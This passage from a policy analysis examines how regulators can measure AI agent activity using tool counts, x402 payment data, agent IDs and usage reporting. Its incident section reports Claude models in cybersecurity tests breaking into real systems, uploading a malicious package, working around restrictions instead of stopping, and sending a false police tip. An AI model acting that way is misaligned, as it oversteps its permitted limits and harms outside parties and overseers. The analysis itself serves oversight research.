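That comparison is between servers and tools, but one server can hold many tools. A consistent comparison requires the total number of servers in January 2025. If each server had the later average of 9.15 tools, Stein's 4,888 tools from that month would have come from about 534 servers. Payment servers' share of all servers would then have fallen slightly, from 8.8% in January 2025 to 8.1% in February 2026.

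The answer changes if early servers were smaller. If they had only six tools each, there would have been about 815 servers in January 2025, and the share that handle payments would have risen from 5.8% to 8.1%. The 34-fold rise in payment servers would then be a 24-fold rise in servers of all kinds multiplied by a 1.4-fold rise in the payment share. In either case, nearly all of the growth comes from the general growth in agent tools. The absolute number still matters to the regulator, because 1,578 payment servers offer more ways to lose money than 47 do, regardless of how much other kinds of servers grew.

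The effects of payment tools are harder to undo than those of most other tools. Stein finds that payment tools are concentrated in cryptocurrency, where transfers are difficult to reverse and regulators have less oversight. This concentration may partly reflect who can publish a tool. Cryptocurrency networks are open, so anyone can write a server that sends cryptocurrency, but a server that makes bank transfers usually needs an agreement with a bank. Banks' own payment agents would be private and wouldn't appear in the census. The concentration is therefore good evidence of what independent developers are building, but weak evidence of the kind of payment that agents will make most often.

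### How many payments agents have made

Cryptocurrency has an advantage for researchers because its networks keep a public record of every transfer. The most widely used system for agent payments is x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When a program asks for a paid service, the service replies with a price, and the program signs a payment in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the network and covers the fee.

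*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis for Base, the network that carries much of this activity. Wallets on Base had made about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025 and more than 138 million little more than a year later. Over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

But anyone can create such payments in bulk, since the facilitator pays the fees and the record doesn't identify who controls a wallet. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced each wallet's funding, grouped wallets that shared a funding source or had suspiciously similar addresses, and checked whether payments left each group.

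| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: both wallets belong to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| The recipient is outside any group that the researchers identified | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, which accounts for about one-fifth of all the payments. They made nearly all of these payments in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another group of 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled only about $356,000.

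Internal payments aren't necessarily fake. A company that manages wallets for many real customers would fund them from one account, and its records could look much like those of fake payments. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine payments. The low end is the $188,000 that went to services listed by name in a public catalogue, and the high end is the $20.3 million that they couldn't prove was fake. Even the lower figure could include payments between related parties whose connection the researchers didn't find.

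These results also weaken some other evidence for growth. Chainalysis found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, which Grigera Naón presents as a sign that agents are starting work sooner. An operator that funds hundreds of its own wallets and immediately spends from them would produce the same change.

Even genuine payments may not come from agents, because an ordinary script can also use x402. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis by the blockchain company TRM Labs, tried to separate agent payments from script payments. It began with $52.7 million in payments on three networks since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million.

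Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The looser one counted wallets whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Wallets that passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over some 16 months. Hodge acknowledges the range may be too low, because an agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price would look like a script.

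Companies with an interest in agent payments also publish adjusted figures. Visa puts x402's adjusted volume since launch at about $15 million. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm's cryptocurrency arm, gives three figures for one 30-day period.

| Source | Scope | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
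| Hodge | Three networks, since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million probably came from agents |
| a16z crypto | One 30-day period | $24 million reported, $3 million found on the network | $1.6 million |
| Visa | Since May 2025 | Not given | $15 million |

The screened figures differ by a factor of 100 or more, but all suggest a small market. Hodge's upper estimate is about $120,000 a month. This is consistent with Breeden's account of consumer payments, in which people have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. None of these figures covers agents that pay by card, trade through an exchange or operate inside a bank.

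### What the payments case implies for risk

In the formula, the raw count of x402 payments probably overstates N, because 85% of them were fictitious or internal. The average payment was about 32 cents, so H is usually small. The likelihood of error or theft is unknown. Individual payments are largely unsupervised, because the agent signs and the facilitator submits each one with no human review in between. Hodge points out that controls designed for people also work badly here. A bank that investigates single payments above $1,000 would miss 100,000 payments of ten cents each, totaling $10,000.

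The x402 data also suggest a risk of correlated failure that server counts could not reveal. One facilitator handled 63.5% of payments on Base. If its system failed or an attacker took control of it, most agent payments on that network could stop or go wrong together, even if many different developers had built the agents. At the present volume, the losses would be small.

In February 2026, the number of payment tools for agents was growing explosively, but little money was moving through them. A regulator who watched only the published servers would have concluded that payments by agents were growing just as fast. The monitor helped identify a new kind of action early and showed that it was hard to reverse. It couldn't show the scale of the risk, and the raw payment count would have made the regulator's estimate worse.

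### Testing the indicators against the 2026 incidents

Real incidents are a harder test of whether the indicators give useful warning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

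A second Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes a July case in which a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The case came to light two months later.

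No public indicator would have flagged these incidents in advance.

| Indicator | Why it would have missed them |
|---|---|
| Published tools | A company's internal tests can use private tools |
| Downloads | A download doesn't reveal what an agent does or whether it is in a test |
| Stakes scores | The scores rate occupations, and a tool that runs code would probably get a medium score |
| Risk scores for API calls | The scoring can't separate tests from real use and drops small clusters |
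| Supervision rates | They describe customers' habits, not a company's control of its own tests |

The API study would probably have missed them because of sampling alone, even if the tests had been in the traffic it covered. Suppose an incident involves 500 tool calls, and the provider's agents make 100 million calls a day for 100 days. A random sample of one million calls would have only a 5% chance of including any of the 500. If it did include one, Anthropic's minimum cluster size would probably exclude it from the published results.

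The indicators did offer a more general warning. Stein observed in March 2026 that agents were increasingly taking consequential actions in the least controlled environments, where they browse the web or control a computer. An agent that can run any command on a machine with internet access can reach systems its operator never intended it to touch. A reader of that study could reasonably have expected incidents of this kind, but not predicted where or when they would happen.

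The incidents also change how to read the high-risk clusters in Anthropic's February study. Even if a cluster of apparent data thefts consists of tests, an assessment of real-world risk can safely exclude it only if the tests were isolated from real systems, and in these incidents they weren't. A better record would mark each run as a test or live use and separately note whether the agent could reach the internet. It would also list the outside addresses the agent contacted, since an unexpected address could reveal within minutes that a test was reaching real systems.

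Such records would also help to estimate p, which the indicators don't measure. Four incidents in 10,000 comparable test runs would imply a rate of 0.04%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.1%. Four in ten million would imply a rate 1,000 times lower. Neither rate would apply directly to the consultant's assistant, because it only moves meetings, while a model in a cybersecurity test is trying to break into systems. A provider would need to count incidents and runs separately for each kind of work.

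## Setting oversight priorities from the measurements

Current indicators can't show a regulator how much harm agents are doing, but they can help it decide where to look first. A regulator could use them in four steps:

1. Scan. Each month, count published tools, skills and downloads in each domain.
2. Flag. Pick out the domains that meet conditions set in advance.
3. Investigate. Interview the firms most likely to be affected and ask providers for usage figures.
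4. Act. Require a safeguard, set a limit, or close the case and record the reason.

The order follows Stein's advice to start with public tools and turn to costlier sources later. The conditions for flagging a domain therefore decide where the regulator spends most of its effort. Four are especially useful:

- The domain is growing faster than agent tools as a whole.
- Agents can take irreversible actions in it.
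- People supervise those actions only lightly.
- Critical firms, such as large banks or hospitals, use the tools.

The growth condition compares a domain's growth with that of agent tools overall because a steep rise in one domain, as with payment tools, may only reflect the overall growth.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists further risk factors for companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). These include access to sensitive data and exposure to outside systems, where an agent may read hidden instructions. A regulator should treat the leak of a confidential record as irreversible, even if the tool that caused it can only read data.

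### Applying the conditions to four domains

| Condition | Browser control | Database editing | Payments | Medication management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth than the whole | Yes, by downloads | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Irreversible actions | Some, such as submitting an order | Some, such as deleting data without a backup | Yes, especially in cryptocurrency | Yes, once a patient takes a wrong dose |
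| Little supervision | Unknown | Yes, in coding agents | Yes, in x402 payments | Unknown |
| Use by critical firms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these entries are rough. The growth entry for browsers uses the download share of all general-purpose tools, and the supervision entry for databases relies on Anthropic's test in which few people refused a dangerous command. The last row is effectively blank because public data rarely identify users, so a regulator has to ask the firms for this information.

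If the table is turned into a score, the ranking of the domains depends entirely on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that "yes" earns one point, "some" or "unknown" half a point, and "no" nothing. All four domains then score 2.5. If irreversibility counts double, payments and medication management lead with 3.5 points each. If growth counts double instead, browser control leads with 3.5 and payments come last with 2.5.

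A simple rule would be easier to defend. The regulator could investigate a domain if agents there can take irreversible actions and at least one of the other three conditions holds. Payments, browser control and database editing would all qualify. For medication management, where it is unknown whether the other three conditions hold, the regulator would first ask a few hospitals whether they use such tools. A tool that looks up the weather would not qualify, however popular it became. The rule should not require growth, because payments would then fail the test.

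| Domain | First question | Who can answer | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser control | How often do agents submit orders or forms, rather than read pages? | Companies that make browser agents | Confirmation before an agent submits anything binding |
| Database editing | Can agents change live data, and has the firm tested its backups? | Firms that run the databases | Read-only access by default |
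| Payments | What share of transactions do agents make, and how large can one be? | Banks and payment companies | Spending limits and identity checks |
| Medication management | Can an agent change a prescription, or only send reminders? | Hospitals, pharmacies and software suppliers | A clinician's approval for every change |

Medication management shows why investigation has to come before action. Stein lists it among the few high-stakes uses for which companies have published official servers, but also finds that medical tools generally support less serious subtasks. A rule against "medication agents" might therefore stop harmless reminder services. The count of healthcare servers, 186 or about 1% of the total, would also miss a private hospital system that changes doses.

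Oversight can include restrictions that fall between a ban and full permission. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it first limited them to its own staff and low-risk systems, and did not allow them to connect to MCP servers. According to IMDA, GovTech has since tested the controls and is now letting other agencies use the agents and letting the agents connect to approved servers.

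### Ranking by volume or by severity

Ranking domains by number of actions can give the opposite order from ranking them by the harm from one mistake. The figures below are invented.

| | Actions a month | Uncaught mistakes | Average loss per mistake | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser control | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £2 | £20,000 |
| Database editing | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £500 | £50,000 |
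| Payments | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | £600 | £30,000 |
| Medication management | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |

Browser control has the highest volume and the lowest severity, the reverse of medication management. Database editing has the highest expected loss. But if one medication action in 100 went wrong instead of one in 1,000, the expected loss from medication management would rise to £100,000, twice that of database editing. Nobody has published the error rates needed to tell which case is correct.

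When error rates are unknown and the potential harm is hard to undo or compensate for, regulators should prioritise investigations by the severity of that harm. For example, they should not wait for large numbers of medication errors before investigating. They should first confirm that at least one organisation has deployed the tool, to avoid investigating tools that nobody uses.

Volume is the better guide for safeguards that add little burden to each action, such as a safer default setting in a popular browser agent. Volume also matters when many agents run on one model and could all fail together. Once investigators have measured error rates, expected loss should replace both rankings, with a separate check for rare disasters that an average would hide.

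One company already ranks actions in this way. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of request to its IT department on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA describes the result:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
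| 30% | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live software | Nothing |

The scheme uses volume and severity for different purposes. The agent handles most of the routine work but none of the most dangerous tenth. Dayos classifies password resets and access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. An attacker who tricks the agent into granting access for an hour could copy files, and revoking the access later would not undo that. The next audit might also be two weeks away. The case study gives no error rates, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works.

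Other organisations seem to make similar choices less formally. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* reports from interviews that organisations mostly deployed agents where they could check the outcome and where errors were limited or reversible.

### What a threshold should cost

Investigators waste time if the threshold is too low, and harm continues if it is too high. Suppose an investigation costs £50,000 and would prevent a £5 million loss if the domain is dangerous. It is worth investigating whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1% (£50,000 divided by £5 million). Even a flag that is wrong 85% of the time would justify an investigation, because it implies a 15% chance of danger.

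The same flag wouldn't justify a restriction, which needs a higher threshold. If restricting a harmless domain costs businesses £4 million, and restricting a dangerous one saves £5 million, the regulator should restrict a domain only when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 44% (4 divided by 9).

False alarms also add up across domains. Stein's classification has 400 clusters of tasks. If a growth test wrongly flagged 5% of them each month, investigators would receive 20 false alarms a month. Requiring growth to persist for three months would remove many of these, but it would also delay the response to real growth. The number of payment servers doubled about every 2.6 months, so it would grow by about 70% during the two extra months. For domains with irreversible actions, the regulator should accept more false alarms rather than wait.

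Nobody has yet established the thresholds for serious harm. Stein leaves this to future models of each sector, which would need to show, for example, what concentration of transfers by agents could make failures spread. A sector regulator is best placed to set such limits because it knows what its firms can absorb. A central body, such as the AI Security Institute, could set the counting rules so that every regulator defines a payment server the same way. Companies also need their own alert thresholds. IMDA suggests alerts when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeats tool calls too often, with a temporary halt for the most serious alerts.

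User numbers are a convenient legal threshold but a poor measure of how severe the harm could be. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 45 million users to identify very large platforms. An agent that changes prescriptions for 2,000 doctors would fall far below that threshold, even though its errors could seriously harm patients.

### How developers could adapt to being counted

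Developers have a reason to manipulate a count once it has consequences for them. If a regulator investigated any payment server with more than 10,000 downloads a month, a developer could split one with 30,000 into four with 7,500 each. Counting downloads by publisher and function would defeat this tactic. A developer could also avoid being counted by describing a payment tool vaguely, since Stein's model classifies servers from their documentation, or by moving the tool to a private server that no census would cover.

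Some changes would be innocent. For example, a company might disappear from the payments count because it replaced its payment tool with a browser tool that customers prefer. Competitors could also inflate one another's download counts.

A regulator can reduce these problems by flagging domains on several indicators and checking a random sample of unflagged ones. It should publish the conditions for flagging a domain, so that firms know what to expect, but not the dates or targets of the checks. Measures closer to the harm are also harder to manipulate. A developer can easily rename a payment tool, but that doesn't change how much money agents move through a bank.

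### Whether to require human approval

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular ways of supervising agents. It says that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but there is good evidence for its narrow claim that people who approve nearly everything catch few dangerous commands. The evidence for its alternative is weaker, since nobody has shown that experienced users who stop approving actions catch mistakes by other means. Software is also unusually easy to test and review, as Anthropic acknowledges, whereas a pharmacist can't test a prescription by running it.

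Most of the disagreement over requiring human approval disappears if the requirement covers only consequential actions. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for large transfers and legal registrations. In Anthropic's API sample, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or eight in every 1,000. A person is much more likely to read eight approval requests than 1,000. At ten seconds each, eight approvals take 80 seconds and 1,000 take about 2.8 hours.

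A regulator could also test Anthropic's preferred standard directly by requiring firms in high-stakes domains to insert harmless test mistakes into agents' work and report how many their staff catch, and how quickly. The results would be more informative than a record of approval clicks. IMDA already recommends that organisations audit human oversight and monitor how often people override an agent.

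### Requiring companies to report use

Researchers were calling for governments to have regular access to usage data before most of today's agents existed. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that tests before release can't predict how a system will affect people, because the harm depends on how they use it. They propose linking information on which sectors have adopted a model, what people do with the applications built on it, and what incidents follow. If a hospital reported a dosing error, for example, investigators could find out how many other hospitals used the same system for the same task.

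The paper's list of data that governments could request includes the volume of use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how much applications use tools. Each item has a drawback. Use by industry would reveal whether critical sectors depend on one company, but it could also show competitors where to expand. Users' prompts contain private information, and details of incidents might help attackers. The paper also raises the question of who should pay for monitoring, since industry-funded monitoring can be poor.

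Stein and colleagues accept that voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but warn that the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Suppose providers with 30% of agent use volunteer their figures, and 0.5% of their agents' actions are irreversible. If the share at the other providers is 2%, the overall share is 1.55%, about three times what the volunteers report. A legal duty to report would remove this bias. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 already allows the Office for National Statistics to require businesses to answer its surveys.

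A duty to report everything would be hard to justify while so few people know which figures matter. The paper notes that mandatory requests work well only when a government knows enough to target them, which is a good reason to run the triage first. A regulator could then require a few totals for each flagged domain, such as the number of irreversible actions and the share of those that a person reviewed, without receiving any conversations.

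Even a legal duty on providers to report use would miss open-weight models that people download and run on their own hardware, because no provider holds a record of that use. The firm that deploys the agent would have to report it instead.

### Identifying agents

When the consultant's assistant emails her client, the client's software may be unable to detect that an agent wrote the message or identify who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID contains a unique identifier and other information, such as the company that runs the system, its safety certificates and any past incidents. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs could link back to the first agent, which would help an investigator trace a harmful campaign to its origin.

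The recipient also needs to know that the ID is genuine. Encrypting the ID in transit prevents an attacker from altering it, and a digital signature helps to prevent an attacker from inventing an ID in a reputable company's name. To prevent an attacker from attaching a real ID to a different agent, the company must also bind the ID to the particular message or action.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with agent IDs, beginning where agents make financial transactions or contact people. A payment service might let agents without IDs make only a few requests an hour, but should not exclude them. The researchers would generally include information about the user in an ID only in high-stakes settings, since an ID that a person's agent uses everywhere could also reveal what that person does.

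Identifiers would also make measurement easier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that governments could use summary statistics from agent IDs to see how widely agents operate in high-risk settings. But early figures would be hard to interpret. If the share of agents that carry IDs rose from 20% to 80%, the measured number of agent payments would quadruple even if the real number stayed the same. A regulator would have to estimate that share separately, perhaps by sending known test agents through the system.

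*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The consultant's firm could track its own agents with local identifiers, but her client would need a global one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists questions that remained open, including where the law should require IDs, when they should identify the user, and whether a central registry is necessary. *AICID* (2026) presents a small working prototype for academic publishing, which gives each AI contributor to research a permanent identifier and a public page that names the underlying model and a human operator.

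### What governments and companies have adopted

Singapore has gone further than most proposals, though mainly through guidance and trials. IMDA launched its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework recommends that every agent have a unique identity tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and that organisations keep a central list of their agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

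In October, the government said that existing guidelines already covered the risks of agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). It had received no reports of an unsupervised agent attacking its agencies' systems, but this is weak reassurance because an agency might not recognise an attacker as an agent. IMDA then introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*).

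A member of parliament proposed a national registry in November, through which anyone dealing with an agent could verify its identity and authority. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government supports the aim but has not committed to a registry. Several smaller projects are under way:

- The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system with banks and AI companies to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction, and to keep a record for audit.
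- IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain-name system could identify agents.
- GovTech is building an internal registry of government agents and the officers responsible for them.

The financial project would be the most useful for measurement, because it would record agents' transactions whichever tools they used.

In 2024, Stein and colleagues pointed to Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, on monitoring after release, and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents. Both cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so whether they apply to an agent depends largely on its intended use. A medication agent fits that class much better than a general browser agent does. At the time, Britain and the United States relied on voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release, and Stein and colleagues proposed extending these agreements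 to usage data. Britain still puts international principles ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

AI companies have also begun to admit outside assessors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

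Embedded assessors could check figures that outsiders currently have to take on trust, such as how many irreversible actions lacked a safeguard. But they can do so only if their agreements, which the companies negotiate themselves, cover usage data. The arrangement complements a legal reporting duty but can't replace one, since it covers only two companies and excludes open-weight models and the firms that deploy agents.

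### When tool counts stop working

The strongest objection to monitoring published tools is that agents may soon not need them. An agent with a browser can make a payment, edit a database or reorder medicine through the same kinds of clicks. Stein also accepts that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

Tool counts could even fall while the activity they are meant to track grows. Suppose agents make 100 payments a day, all through dedicated payment tools. A year later they make 300, of which 280 go through browsers. Use of payment tools has fallen by 80%, while payments by agents have tripled. The shift to browsers also makes the tools harder to govern. A company can block a tool that sends cryptocurrency, but blocking the browser also stops the agent from reading the news.

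Stein's first reply is to track skills, since even a general-purpose agent needs instructions for specialised work. This should work for tasks that many organisations repeat in the same way, but it will work less well for one-off tasks and for banks or hospitals, which have little reason to publish their procedures. A more capable model may also not need written instructions, so skills could lose their value as a measure for the same reason that tools do.

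A regulator could examine whole agent systems, including their permissions and approval settings. The code inspection in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* could reveal that an agent is allowed to use a browser without asking for approval, which a tool catalogue can't show. But most companies don't publish their code, and permissions don't show what the agent does on the websites it visits.

The best response is to count actions on the platforms that receive them. A bank records a payment whether the agent used a payment tool, a browser or code it wrote. But agents can be hard to tell from people. Many coding agents leave a signature in the GitHub records that Anthropic has used to follow their spread, whereas an agent that logs in to a bank's website with its user's password may look like the user. Platform counts can therefore replace tool counts only if agents identify themselves or the platforms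 learn to recognise them.

Of the four domains, payments and prescriptions are the obvious places to start with this approach, because banks and pharmacies are already regulated and keep detailed records. Browser actions are spread over millions of websites, though a few large sites could account for much of the total. Actions in a company's internal database have no outside recipient, so the regulator would depend on the company's own logs.

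Tool counts are still worth collecting in the meantime because they are easy to collect and can give early warning. A regulator could compare them every quarter with the records of a few receiving platforms. If payments by agents kept rising at the banks while the number of payment tools levelled off, the regulator should stop using the tool count to judge the scale of payments and use it only to spot new kinds of tool.
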